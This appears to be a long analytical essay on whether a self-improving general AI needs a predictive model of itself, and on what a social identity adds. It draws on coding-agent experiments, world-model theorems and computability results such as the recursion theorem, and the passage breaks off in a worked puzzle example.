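# Whether a General AI Needs a Model of Itself to Improve Itself, and What a Social Identity Adds

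## What counts as a self-model, as self-improvement and as necessary

A self-improving AI helps to change itself so that it performs better. The idea is almost as old as AI research. In the 1960s the statistician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could design an even better one. Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, expected a rapid evolution in which the machine "improves both itself and its model of itself". Yampolskiy (2015) quotes both in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*.

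Minsky took it for granted that self-improvement and a self-model go together. The question is whether a general AI, meaning one that can learn and carry out a wide range of tasks, needs a predictive model of itself as well as one of its environment to improve itself. If it deals with people or other AI systems, it may also need to represent how they see it, what role it has and which of its copies count as itself. It is unclear whether that requires a further model or whether one predictive model covers everything. People who disagree about these questions often mean different things by "self-model", "self-improvement" and "necessary".

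### A coding agent that edits itself

A coding agent that fixes bugs in other people's software has two parts. One is a language model, a neural network that produces text and whose behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights. The other is the scaffold, the ordinary program code, prompts, tools and memory that let the model open files, run commands and keep notes. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) writes the agent as a pair (θ, Σ), with θ for the weights and Σ for the scaffold. Suppose the agent solves 40 out of 100 test problems, and its owners ask it to raise that number by editing its own scaffold. Each round of editing produces a new Σ, while θ never changes. The 100 problems serve as an external evaluator, a test outside the system that determines whether a change is kept.

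Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025) built an agent of this kind in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*. In each round, the current version is scored on a set of benchmarks (standard collections of problems) and stored with its score in an archive. The best version so far is then instructed to look through the archive, identify an improvement and write it into the code. The formula for choosing the best version gives half its weight to the benchmark score and a quarter each to speed and low cost. Robeyns and colleagues contrast their agent with ADAS, an earlier design in which a second, fixed agent rewrites the one that does the tasks, which they do not count as self-improvement. The distinction also matters for self-models, because whatever the rewriting agent in ADAS works out about its target is knowledge of another system.

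### Four meanings of "self-model"

In the broad sense, a self-model is information a system holds about its own workings, abilities or behaviour that it can use to predict what it will do or how a change would affect it. A world model is information it can use to predict how its environment responds to its actions. Authors use "self-model" for at least four things, and the coding agent could have some of them without the others.

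One possible self-model is a static description. The agent's code repository fully describes its scaffold, and the agent can open those files like any others. In the late 1940s, John von Neumann worked out that a self-reproducing machine needs a similar description of itself, stored on a tape, as well as a working mechanism. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) starts its account of self-improving AI from his design. But the agent still has to run the code or reason about it to learn what it will do. The repository also leaves out the weights, which determine much of how the agent will handle a given bug.

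Unlike the description, a predictive model can forecast what the agent will do (will it solve this problem?) or what an edit would change (would a tool for small file edits raise the solve rate?). An agent might be good at one kind of prediction and poor at the other. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Darzi, Balija and He, 2026) gives a very small example of predicting an edit's effect. Its coding agent has to choose which proposed edit to pursue before anyone has tested it. A linear formula ranks the proposals from nine numbers: the solve rate of the version that proposed the edit, and eight features of the code change. Darzi and colleagues fit the formula on 96 earlier edits with known outcomes. The formula predicts something about the agent without containing an account of how the agent works or a notion of "I".

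Metacognition is monitoring and steering one's own thinking or learning, as when an agent estimates that it will probably fail at a task and asks for help. Introspection is learning about one's own states in a way that outside observers of one's behaviour cannot. A coding agent that estimates its solve rate from the archive of test scores is not introspecting, because anyone with access to the archive could make the same estimate. Zhang and colleagues instead use "introspection" to mean a program's capacity to simulate and evaluate its own operation.

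Self-locating knowledge is knowing that a system described in the third person is oneself. The owners could give the coding agent its own repository under the name "Agent 7" and ask it to raise Agent 7's score. It could read the code, predict the effect of an edit and make the edit without knowing that it is Agent 7. Perry (1979), in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, describes following a trail of sugar round a supermarket in search of the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that he was that shopper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) reports a metaphor for what he had lacked, the "you are here" arrow on a map. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to language models, which can have a lot of information about how developers train and test models of their type without knowing that they are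 such models.

Social identity is what an agent represents about itself in its dealings with others: how they see it, its role and commitments, and which copies or versions count as itself. For example, if other agents review the coding agent's edits, a reviewer may trust it with small fixes but not with security code. Version 12 may have promised the reviewer to leave a certain module alone. It is not obvious whether that promise binds version 13, and the source code does not settle the question.

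*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) gives the most exact definition of the part about copies. It defines a "self-conception" as something that identifies an object, process or collection as what "I" refers to, and yields judgments about whether that thing survives a given operation. The candidates for "I" are the weights, the running instance, the model family, the goal and the preferences. If the coding agent is its weights, it survives every scaffold edit unchanged, but if it is its running instance, it ends each time the process stops, even if an identical process starts a second later. Yampolskiy raised the same puzzle about self-improvement, asking what "self" refers to when most of the source code changes from one generation to the next. He suggested, half-seriously, renaming the subject "recursive source-code improvement".

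### Explicit or implicit, partial or complete, inside or outside

A self-model is explicit if engineers can identify it as a part of the system. For example, *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (Yang, 2026), a design proposal without an implementation, specifies a record with separate fields for the agent's capabilities, its identity and lineage, its relationships with its owner and other agents, and its own improvement process. An implicit self-model is information about the system in a network's weights or activity that nobody deliberately put there as a self-model. *Marti-5* (2025) builds an explicit self-model into its architecture but says that ordinary deep networks might develop something functionally similar on their own. A coding agent with no self-model file may therefore still have an implicit self-model.

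Yampolskiy argues that a system would need all of its memory to model itself completely, leaving none to record the output, and that any memory added for the output would become another part to model. This regress is a problem for a system that tries to simulate itself in full detail while it runs, but not for a partial model such as the nine-number formula, which leaves out most of the detail. Even Zhang and colleagues, whose formal argument concerns complete self-modification, do not require a literal copy of every weight.

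A self-model can also sit outside the system. In Yang's design, the language model may interpret the record, but outside services write the authoritative fields. Capability estimates come from benchmark results, and identity and permissions come from signed files. Yang's reason is that a language model's statement about itself is not trustworthy just because the model produced it. Whether such an agent "has" a self-model then depends on where one draws its boundary. Whether an improvement counts as self-improvement also depends on that boundary. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that recursive improvement can run through AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computers together, with no single AI rewriting itself. In that case, the engineers may hold the knowledge that guides the changes.

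### Self-modification, weak and strong self-improvement

Calling a change an improvement requires a way to measure it. Yampolskiy observes that any change trades a gain in some areas against a loss in others, and asks how to compare a program that is better at chess with one that is better at poker. For the coding agent, the benchmark score defines improvement. General AI has no agreed test, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists this "evaluation problem" among the things that could stall self-improvement.

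Self-improvement is a change to an AI system that the system at least partly produces and that makes it perform better. An agent that revises an answer before submitting it improves the answer but doesn't change itself. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) calls this local improvement and distinguishes it from changes that persist into later tasks. The usual terms obscure this difference. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) says that terms such as self-refine, self-reward and self-play cover projects that differ greatly in ambition.

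Yampolskiy sorts self-changing software into three levels:

- Self-modification changes the code without making the program better at anything. A computer virus that rewrites itself to escape detection does this.
- Weak self-improvement raises performance within a design that stays the same. A genetic algorithm, which varies a program's parameters and keeps the settings that score best on a fixed measure, is a common case. The gains shrink as the easy finds run out.
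- Strong or recursive self-improvement also improves the ability to make further improvements, so that the system could replace its original algorithm with a quite different one, and do so repeatedly.

Yampolskiy knew of no working example of the strong kind in 2015. The standard theoretical example is Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a program that may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite is beneficial. Zhang and colleagues restated the levels in July 2026 and judged that no deployed system had convincingly reached the strong one. *From AGI to ASI* finds weak recursive loops already at work, but it includes loops that involve people, such as AI-assisted chip design.

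If the coding agent writes itself a better file-editing tool and its solve rate rises, that is weak self-improvement. The same tool might also help it edit its own scaffold in the next round, which is the compounding Robeyns and colleagues hope for. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) would call the process recursive if the retained change alters how the agent produces its next improvement. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) also requires the changed process to make the next improvement better than a frozen copy of the old process would. The stricter test seems right, since a new tool could also make the next round worse.

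A rising benchmark score does not by itself show that an agent is getting better at improving itself. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) notes that an agent's present score does not always match its potential for further self-improvement. A self-model that is to guide recursive improvement therefore has to predict how good an edit will leave the agent at making later edits, which is harder than predicting the solve rate.

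### Three senses of "necessary"

A self-model might be logically necessary for self-improvement, meaning that no system could improve itself without one. A single counterexample would refute that claim. Yampolskiy distinguishes systems that find improvements by brute force, testing possible programs until one qualifies, from systems with enough scientific competence to engineer and test their own replacements. A coding agent that changed its scaffold at random and kept whatever scored higher would be using brute force, and it would not have to predict anything about itself. Zhang and colleagues argue that self-simulation is a "candidate necessary condition" for complete, autonomous recursive self-improvement in their formal setting. Their claim of logical necessity does not cover the coding agent, which leaves its weights unchanged and relies on an outside benchmark.

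A self-model might instead be necessary to compete. Systems without one could improve, but systems with one would improve more on the same budget. Theorists measure such shortfalls as regret, the gap between an agent's performance and the best possible performance. How much a self-model reduces this gap depends on how much money and time each test takes. Predicting which edits will work saves little if the agent can try thousands for a few cents each, but it saves a great deal if each trial means training a new language model for weeks.

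A self-model might also be inevitable, arising whether or not anyone designs it. Berglund and colleagues think it plausible that a language model's picture of the world will come to include what kind of model it is and who created it, because this makes the picture more accurate, even if it doesn't help the model predict text. But a self-model could arise in every capable system without contributing to self-improvement, so evidence that self-models appear does not show that systems need them to improve themselves.

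### Three senses of "separately"

The coding agent's scaffold is a set of files on the same disk as the files the agent edits. The agent is therefore an embedded agent, meaning that it is part of the world it reasons about. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) stresses that all real agents are embedded, since they depend on their environment for resources and it can damage them. A world model that covers the disk already covers the scaffold. Hibbard's earlier *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) suggested that an agent's environment model should include a model of the agent's own implementation, so that the agent can evaluate the consequences of changing it. If the same model also covers other agents, it is a joint model, which is a single predictive model of the agent's own actions, the environment and all other agents. A joint model might also cover reputation, since what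 a reviewer thinks of the coding agent is a fact about the reviewer.

"Modelled separately" can mean that the agent has information about itself that it cannot derive from what it already represents about the world and other agents. It can also mean that the self-model is a separate component, such as a file, a module or a group of neurons, that an engineer could remove while leaving the rest in place. Or it can mean that some training is aimed specifically at the self-model.

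Hao and Ho install each self-conception in a language model with 1,200 short question-and-answer dialogues about what the model is. This training is separate, but it changes the same network that holds everything else the model has learned, so it need not create a separate component. Yang's record stores relationships in their own field, which is a separate component. That does not show whether the field would hold anything that a good model of the other agents lacks.

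### Which evidence bears on which question

The question about self-improvement is then whether a general AI must have a predictive self-model, beyond its world model, to improve itself weakly or recursively, and in which sense of "must". Readable source code alone doesn't count as such a self-model, and the self-model doesn't have to include self-locating knowledge. The coding agent is also a narrow case, because it can easily score every edit on a benchmark. Even if it can do without a self-model, a general AI with no such benchmark might need one.

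Social identity here means how others see an agent, what it has committed to and which copies count as itself. The question is whether, in an agent that already has a joint model, social identity must be separate as information, as a component or in training.

| Kind of evidence | What it can settle | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs | Whether a self-model is logically required, and what low regret implies about the information inside an agent | They hold only for agents that meet the assumptions |
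| Conceptual arguments | Whether a case is coherent at all, such as improvement without self-locating knowledge | They give no costs or frequencies |
| Controlled experiments | Whether adding or removing a self-model changes how well a system competes | Removing an explicit self-model may leave an implicit one in place |
| Tests of language models | Whether self-knowledge arises without design | A model may have the knowledge and make no use of it when improving itself |
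| Observation of AI development | What self-improvement relies on at present | Many things change at once, and people take part in the loop |
| Studies of people, animals and groups of AI agents | Whether social identity and self-prediction come apart | Human and animal minds have an evolutionary history that software lacks |

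## Proofs that capable agents must model their environment, and whether they extend to the agent itself

The strongest support for the claim that a capable agent needs a self-model would be a theorem. Several researchers have proved theorems that capable agents need a world model. If an agent's own code counts as part of its world, these theorems might also imply that it needs a self-model, depending on what the proofs assume.

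### The good regulator theorem

The oldest of these results concerns regulators, which hold a system steady against disturbances. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, give the example of a hunter firing at a pheasant. The bird's angle, the wind and the light all vary. The bird and the gun belong to the system, and the hunter's brain is the regulator. Each event in the system and the regulator's response together produce an outcome. They define successful regulation as keeping the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible. Entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same and grows as the outcomes spread out more evenly.

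Suppose a regulator sometimes gives one response to an event and sometimes another, and the two lead to different outcomes. Shifting probability towards the more common outcome would lower the entropy, so the regulator is not optimal. An optimal regulator's responses to a given event must therefore all lead to the same outcome, and it could drop all but one of them without doing worse. The simplest optimal regulator thus has one fixed response to each event. Conant and Ashby call this mapping from events to responses a model. They concluded that anyone who wants a good regulator has to build such a model, and that the same is true of the brain.

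Conant and Ashby's theorem sets a very weak standard for a model, since a fixed response to each event is enough. A householder who wants a dry floor could keep the window shut whatever the weather. The floor would always be dry, so the regulation would be perfect, but the "model" would map sun, rain and snow alike to a shut window, and nobody could learn anything about the weather from it. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) makes this objection, arguing that the theorem shows only that the regulator's behaviour is deterministic, and that a regulator that does the same thing in every state would qualify. Conant and Ashby themselves accepted that some optimal regulators are not models of their systems, and described those as "unnecessarily complex". For self-improvement, the more serious gap is that their mapping does not predict what an untried action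 would do.

### Reading a world model off an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues set out to prove that any general agent that handles a wide enough range of long tasks must have learned to predict its environment, whatever its architecture or training. This would contradict the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour needs no internal model because the world is its own best model.

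The environment has a finite number of states. When the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, it lands in state *s′* with some probability P, and these probabilities never change. The agent always sees which state it is in, has at least two actions, and can eventually get from any state to any other. In this setting, a world model is a table of estimates of all these probabilities.

The agent is a goal-conditioned policy, a rule that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, and its depth *n* is the number of sub-goals. A goal can also include alternatives, as in one of the paper's examples, where a maintenance robot may either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault. The failure rate δ measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible policy. If that policy achieves a goal with probability 0.8, an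 agent with δ = 0.1 achieves it with probability at least 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The theorem assumes that the agent meets this standard on every goal up to depth *n*, although the proof uses only a small set of them.

The proof recovers P by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose a coding agent can run a flaky test, which passes on some runs and fails on others even though the code is the same. The true chance of a pass is 0.7. The agent gets this goal:

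- start with action A, then run the test ten times and get at most *k* passes; or
- start with action B, then run the test ten times and get more than *k* passes.

Actions A and B only register a choice, after which the agent can't influence the number of passes, so a good agent picks the more probable branch. At *k* = 6, the probability of more than six passes is 0.65, so the agent starts with B. At *k* = 7, the probability of at most seven passes is 0.62, so it starts with A. Raising *k* from 0 to 10 and noting where the agent switches from B to A therefore gives the median number of passes, which is 7. Dividing by ten gives 0.7. This method doesn't require looking inside the agent or asking it for a probability.

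A less than perfect agent may switch too early or too late, but δ limits by how much. Picking the wrong branch at *k* = 6 would cut the chance of success from 0.65 to 0.35, a loss of 46 per cent, which δ = 0.1 rules out. The agent has leeway only where the two branches are almost equally likely. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and result fills in the whole table, and each estimate P̂ satisfies

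|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

Each run of the test takes two sub-goals, one for getting into position and running it and one for the result. The opening choice adds another, so N runs have depth n = 2N + 1, which explains the 2 and the n − 1 in the formula. For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.25 at depth 10 and about 0.075 at depth 100.

Greater depth can compensate for a high failure rate. An agent with δ = 0.9 may achieve only a tenth of the best possible success rate, yet at depth 1,000 its choices still determine P = 0.5 to within about 0.07. The bound is less informative for rare events. If P = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, the bound at depth 100 is about 0.015, which is larger than P, so an agent could treat the event as impossible and still satisfy the bound.

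Richens and colleagues note that the theorem shows that the agent's policy contains the information, but not that the agent uses it, for example to plan. They also tried the extraction on simulated agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The average error fell from 0.171 to 0.031 as the agents' experience grew from 500 steps to 10,000 and the depth of the goals grew from 10 to 200. The extraction worked even though every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. But these agents planned with an explicit model that they had learned from experience, so the experiment tests the extraction method and provides no evidence that an agent built without a model would acquire one.

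The result does not hold for agents that look only one step ahead. Richens and colleagues consider an agent that is optimal at every goal it must reach immediately after its first action, and prove that nobody can recover any part of the table from its choices. If all actions in a state have the same effects, for example, every choice is optimal whatever the value of P, so the choices carry no information about P. A one-step agent has to know which action is best, but not how likely that action is to work. Similarly, an improvement loop that picks each edit only for its immediate effect on a score needs only a ranking of edits, such as the one Darzi and colleagues' nine-number formula produces.

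### Random choices, hidden states and average performance

The theorem assumes an agent that sees its whole environment and never acts at random. Real agents violate both assumptions, and *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes them.

An agent that tosses a coin on every either-or goal succeeds half the time, which is always at least half of the best possible rate. An agent that can randomise and has δ = 0.5 could therefore make choices that reveal nothing about what it knows, so Cifuentes's theorem requires δ to be below one half. The error bound is also looser for agents that can randomise. With P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and fifty runs of the test, it is about 0.12, compared with 0.075 for an agent that never randomises. For agents that don't randomise, Cifuentes shows that much simpler goals are enough, such as "either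 three passes in a row or five failures in a row".

The extension to hidden states holds even if all states look the same to the agent, because the goals have no deadline. An agent that moves at random will eventually come across the right state and take the right action as often as the goal requires. It needs knowledge only for the opening choice between the branches. The goals also refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve one without ever finding out that it has. Cifuentes points out that the result can fail if the goals refer instead to what the agent observes. If everything looks the same, an agent can be optimal at all such goals without knowing any of the probabilities. A penalty for slowness might also make the theorem false.

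Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, weakens the assumption about competence. The agent no longer has to do well on every goal, only on average over a set of them. For an average regret of δ̄ and *n* runs per goal, the average error in the recovered table is at most

t/√n + δ̄/c + a term that shrinks like 1/n

where *t* and *c* depend on how lopsided a bet must be before it counts, and *c* is always below 1. More runs shrink every term except δ̄/c. An agent with an average regret of 0.1 could therefore be wrong by 0.1 on average however deep its goals, whereas the bound that Richens and colleagues derived goes to zero with depth for any δ below 1. Average competence is a more realistic assumption, and this is its price.

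Nayebi also proves results about agents that see only part of their environment, using bets on what they will observe after a given series of actions. One result is that an agent with low regret must have a memory that distinguishes situations where the right bets differ sharply. Suppose a coding agent sees the same file on two occasions, but on one of them it has just changed the database that the file depends on. If the tests will very probably pass in one case and fail in the other, an agent whose memory doesn't distinguish the two cases must often bet wrongly in at least one of them. A related result is that an agent with low regret must keep track of which hidden regime it is in, where hidden regimes are background conditions that reverse the right answer to the same question.

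Nayebi's result on modularity bears on whether a self-model has to be a separate component. It applies when tasks fall into blocks, such as one about databases and another about web pages. To achieve low regret overall, the agent must then keep in memory the distinctions that matter within each block. Nayebi calls this "informational modularity". It doesn't require separate memory components, since a single undivided memory that keeps all the distinctions would satisfy the theorem. A block of tasks about the agent itself could therefore force it to hold information about itself, but not to keep that information in a separate component.

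### Putting the agent's own code into the environment

These theorems are about environments, and none of the papers applies them to an agent's own code. The argument that follows extrapolates from their results and has not been published.

If we count only the fixed weights of the coding agent as the agent, the scaffold it can edit is part of its environment. An edit is then an action, and the edited version's solve rate on a benchmark is a result, like the result of the flaky test. The theorem by Richens and colleagues would apply if the agent were good at either-or goals about edits, such as "add the search tool ten times, starting from the same version each time, and see the solve rate rise either at most six times or more than six times". The agent's choices would then encode how likely each edit is to raise the solve rate of each version.

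That information would be a predictive self-model in the broad sense, since the solve rate depends on how the weights behave inside the scaffold. It would not have to be a separate component. The agent also would not have to know that the scaffold is its own, because the argument is the same if the files are named "Agent 7". The result on regimes adds a more modest requirement: if the same edit helps version 12 and harms version 13, and the two look alike when the agent chooses, an agent with low regret must remember which version is installed.

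However, this conclusion holds only for agents that are skilled at these bets, and an agent can improve itself without that skill. In an environment where every state is reachable from every other, an agent that edits its scaffold at random will eventually arrive at any version within reach. For the goal "eventually reach a solve rate of 60 per cent", random editing is therefore an optimal policy with a failure rate of zero, provided that a version with that solve rate exists. The bets require a model because the agent must judge in advance which of two results is more likely. The theorems therefore don't support the idea that a self-model is logically necessary for self-improvement. They also don't show whether an agent needs one to compete, because the proofs put no limit on the resources it can use.

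#### Where the extension breaks

The argument also depends on the weights staying fixed. Each proof concerns a single policy that is outside the environment and chooses every action. If an early edit changes the part of the agent that chooses actions, a different policy carries out the remaining trials. The theorem's assumption covers only the original policy, so the new one could have any failure rate.

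Putting the whole agent into the state creates a deeper problem. The theorem requires a probability for every action in every state, including actions the agent doesn't take. But if the state contains all of the agent's code, the state and the goal together determine what a deterministic agent will do next, so the probabilities for all other actions describe things that cannot happen in that state. This difficulty arises for embedded agents in general.

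Leaving the code out of the state doesn't help. Suppose the action is "attempt this bug fix", and it succeeds 40 per cent of the time before an edit and 50 per cent afterwards. If the state doesn't record the edit, the probability of success changes while the state stays the same, but the theorem requires fixed probabilities. Richens and colleagues mention an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt, which shows that agents that adapt to changed environments must learn a causal model, but it covers changes to the agent's surroundings, not to the agent itself.

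Self-editing may also violate the assumption that the agent can get from any state to any other, because an edit that breaks the file-editing tool may leave the agent unable to undo it. Engineers can restore a backup, but then the guarantee depends on them. The bound is also weak for rare events. A self-improving system should know if an edit has a 1 per cent chance of disabling it, but at depth 100 the theorem still holds if the agent treats that chance as zero.

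An agent also cannot see some parts of itself. A language model, for example, can read its scaffold but has no direct view of its weights. Cifuentes's result for hidden states would cover the weights only if the agent's goals referred to them. Owners are more likely to ask for something observable, such as a higher score, and an optimal agent may not need to know the hidden probabilities to pursue such a goal. Nayebi's theorems suit this case better, because the bets can be about scores. They could show that the agent must predict how an edit will affect its score, but not that it must represent why.

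#### What the goals never test

Even when all the other assumptions hold, no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test, as Nayebi observes. A coding agent that has only worked on other people's bugs might reach zero regret on them and still be unable to predict how an edit to its own scaffold would turn out. Its general knowledge of code might carry over, but the theorems do not guarantee it.

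Testing such edits occasionally may not be enough. In the result on blocks of tasks, the bound for each block is a constant times the overall regret, divided by that block's share of the tasks. Suppose 1 per cent of an agent's tasks concern its own scaffold and its average regret is also 1 per cent. The agent could then fail all of those tasks and do the rest perfectly, so the bound would not constrain what it knows about itself. If half of the tasks concerned the scaffold, the same regret would limit the agent's ignorance to at most about 6 per cent of the relevant cases, counting only bets at odds of 75 to 25 or better.

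Recursive self-improvement also needs predictions of how good version 13 will be at producing version 14. An agent can bet well on the solve rate without making these predictions, and few benchmarks cover so long a horizon.

Even perfect performance on the tests does not guarantee that an agent has all the self-knowledge it could use. Nayebi proves that the recovered probabilities generally do not settle counterfactual questions, which ask what would have happened on the same occasion under a different action. For example, two edits that each raise the score half the time might succeed on the same occasions, or one might succeed exactly when the other fails. The agent's choices would be the same in both cases. It could therefore judge very accurately which edits tend to work and still be unable to tell whether the edit it made caused today's improvement.

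#### A theorem about systems that regulate themselves

One published result covers agents that act on themselves. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) repairs the 1970 theorem by using a different notion of a model. The repaired version applies to an animal that regulates its own body temperature as well as to a thermostat that regulates a room.

Virgo and colleagues treat the agent and its environment as two coupled machines. An observer decides which combinations of agent state and environment state count as good. The agent is a good regulator if some set of good combinations is closed, meaning that once the pair of machines is in the set, it never leaves. For each of the agent's internal states, the observer can list the environment states that occur with it in that set. This list serves as what the agent "believes" about its environment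 when it is in that internal state. Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs always change consistently as the agent acts and receives new input, so every good regulator can be interpreted as having a model.

The result has two limitations when applied to self-improvement. First, the model is of the environment, even when the agent is regulating itself. Under the theorem, an animal that keeps its temperature steady has beliefs about the weather, but not necessarily about its own body. Second, the model may be trivial. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which does its job with only one internal state and so has a single belief that never changes. They accept that the theorem applies to the doorstop but advise against taking that interpretation very seriously.

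Counting the scaffold as part of the environment would give the agent beliefs about its scaffold, but those beliefs might be as empty as those attributed to the doorstop. To show that self-improvement requires a self-model, a theorem would have to let the agent's actions change its policy and define competence for the whole line of successors, not only the first agent. The agent's goals would have to depend on how well its successors perform several versions ahead. None of these five papers contains such a theorem.

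## Proofs about programs that rewrite themselves

The theorems about world models concern an agent that stays the same while it acts. Computability theory, which studies what programs can and cannot do, has results about programs that read, run and rewrite their own code. Zhang and colleagues use these results to argue that a system can keep improving itself without outside help only if it can simulate itself.

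### How a program can contain its own description

A program can reproduce its own source code without storing a literal copy of it, which would have to contain another copy, and so on without end. Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine avoids this regress by using one description in two ways. Its constructor, A, builds whatever a tape describes. Its copier, B, duplicates a tape without interpreting it, and its controller, C, runs both. The tape describes A, B and C, but not itself. C runs B to duplicate the tape, runs A to build a new machine from one copy, and attaches another copy to the new machine, which can then repeat the process.

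A quine, which is a program that prints its own source code, works the same way. Here is one in the programming language Python:

```
s = 's = %r; print(s %% s)'; print(s % s)
```

The text in quotation marks is a template for the whole program, with a slot (`%r`) where the template goes. The final instruction inserts the template into its own slot and prints the result, with `%%` becoming a single `%`. The program uses the template twice, as a pattern to follow and as text to copy, like von Neumann's tape.

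The logician Stephen Kleene proved a general result of this kind, his second recursion theorem, in 1938. For any procedure f that turns one program text into another and always finishes, there is a program e that behaves exactly like f(e). To prove this, for any program u, let d(u) be a program that runs u on u's own text and then runs whatever program comes out. Let v be a program that turns any text x into f(d(x)), and let e be d(v). Then e runs v on v's own text, which produces f(d(v)). Since d(v) is e, this is f(e), which e then runs.

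If f turns x into a program that prints x, then e is a quine. More generally, the theorem lets a programmer write any program as if its own source code were stored in a variable. Such a program can simulate itself for some number of steps T, which the mathematician Nigel Cutland called "introspection". Without this limit, it would simulate itself simulating itself, and so on, and never finish.

### From self-simulation to self-modification

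Zhang and colleagues add two steps to the self-simulation, f_T. An evaluator V assesses the record of the simulated run, and a modifier M uses the result to write new source code. The whole procedure is f = M∘V∘f_T, which simulates, evaluates and then modifies. The new program applies the same procedure to itself, producing a sequence of programs S₀, S₁, S₂, … The recursion theorem is needed only for S₀, because each successor inherits the mechanism for reading its own source.

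They make a slip in applying the theorem. Applied directly to f, the theorem yields a program that behaves like its own modified version, so the modification could at most make it faster. They need a program that *outputs* its modified version, which the theorem provides when applied to a procedure that turns x into a program that prints f(x). The definitions in their appendix describe this second kind of program.

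Under the completeness theorem (A1), a program that can read and modify itself can reach any source code through a finite series of self-modifications, and every program along the way can still read and modify itself. The proof uses an evaluator that accepts every change and a modifier that goes through all possible texts in order of length, storing each in a spare part of the program. The modifier eventually reaches the target text, and a last step installs it. To replace the code that does the modifying, the program installs new code, hands control to it and then overwrites the old code.

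The proof relies on a specially chosen modifier. A program whose modifier always returned the source unchanged would make no progress. The theorem therefore shows that every part of the program can be edited, but not that the edits improve it. The proof also doesn't depend on self-prediction, since the evaluator ignores the simulation.

### What the necessity theorem requires

The necessity theorem (A2) applies to finite systems capable of "complete directed self-modification", meaning that they can work out and make any edit to any region of their source without changing the rest. The systems must also be self-contained, so nothing outside supplies them with their own code. Zhang and colleagues prove that such a system must store a description of its whole working part, along with machinery that reads and expands the description, as a quine does.

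The proof starts from the empty edit, which changes nothing. The successor is then identical to the original, so a system that can write out this successor can write out its own entire source. A finite text cannot contain a complete copy of itself and anything more, so the system must regenerate its source from a description.

This argument assumes that a system changes itself by writing out a complete successor. A program that edits itself in place could replace line 12 without any record of lines 1 to 11, and could leave itself unchanged by doing nothing. More importantly, the theorem provides only a static description. The system doesn't have to run this description or predict anything from it, so the theorem doesn't show that self-improvement requires a predictive self-model.

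That stronger claim is a conjecture. Von Neumann thought that machines below a certain level of complexity could build only simpler machines, while machines above it could build more complex ones. By analogy, Zhang and colleagues propose an "introspection threshold", a critical level of self-modelling at or above which each round of self-improvement brings real gains. Below it, they suggest, errors accumulate and improvement stalls or reverses. They have no way to measure the threshold and leave open whether it is sharp or gradual.

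They also use Rice's theorem to prove a limit on evaluators (A3). By that theorem, no general procedure can decide whether a program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. This means no evaluator can recognise every improvement without making mistakes, so theirs checks only what happens within T steps.

| Claim by Zhang and colleagues | Status |
|---|---|
| A program can simulate itself for a limited number of steps | Proved, from the recursion theorem |
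| Self-modification can reach every source code | Proved, with a modifier chosen for the purpose |
| A self-contained system that can make any edit to itself must store its own description | Proved for systems that write out whole successors |
| No evaluator can always tell whether a rewrite is an improvement | Proved, from Rice's theorem |
| Sustained recursive self-improvement requires introspection | Conjectured |
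| Present language models have not been shown to cross the threshold | A judgement based on experiments and on how the models are built |

The coding agent from the first section fails two of the necessity theorem's conditions. It isn't self-contained, because it reads its scaffold from files supplied by the operating system. Its self-modification isn't complete, because it never edits its weights. Zhang and colleagues accept that the theorem doesn't cover systems that receive their own code from outside, but they regard such systems as dependent on outside support.

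The theorem holds whether or not the agent relies on an outside benchmark. A benchmark can replace the evaluator V, but the system still needs access to its own code to make the edit it has chosen. Even if people scored every version, a self-contained system that could rewrite any part of itself by writing out successors would need a stored description of itself.

The theorem doesn't cover a loop that makes random edits and keeps whatever scores higher, because such a loop is not directed. Zhang and colleagues associate blind change with degeneration, but in their account of von Neumann's machine, random changes to the tape sometimes give later generations useful new functions. Random change leads to improvement when something, such as a benchmark, selects among the results.

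Zhang and colleagues review self-improving language-model systems that change prompts, stored skills, weights or scaffold code. They find no evidence that any of these systems has complete access to itself. The systems do improve, although the gains usually level off. This is consistent with a threshold, but Zhang and colleagues also name another cause, the loss of variety when models train on their own output, which would affect even a system with a perfect self-model.

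### A program that chooses its own search depth

An invented example shows what bounded self-simulation can do and how much computation it takes. A program solves sliding puzzles by looking a fixed number of moves ahead, and its source contains the line "depth = 4". Looking d moves ahead takes 3^d steps per puzzle. The program can use up to 1,000,000 steps for 1,000 puzzles, an average of 1,000 each.

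Before it starts, it simulates five versions of itself on ten practice puzzles. The versions differ only in depth, and each gets T = 10,000 steps.

| Depth | Steps per puzzle | Puzzles finished within 10,000 steps | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 81 | 10 | 4 |
| 5 | 243 | 10 | 6 |
| 6 | 729 | 10 | 8 |
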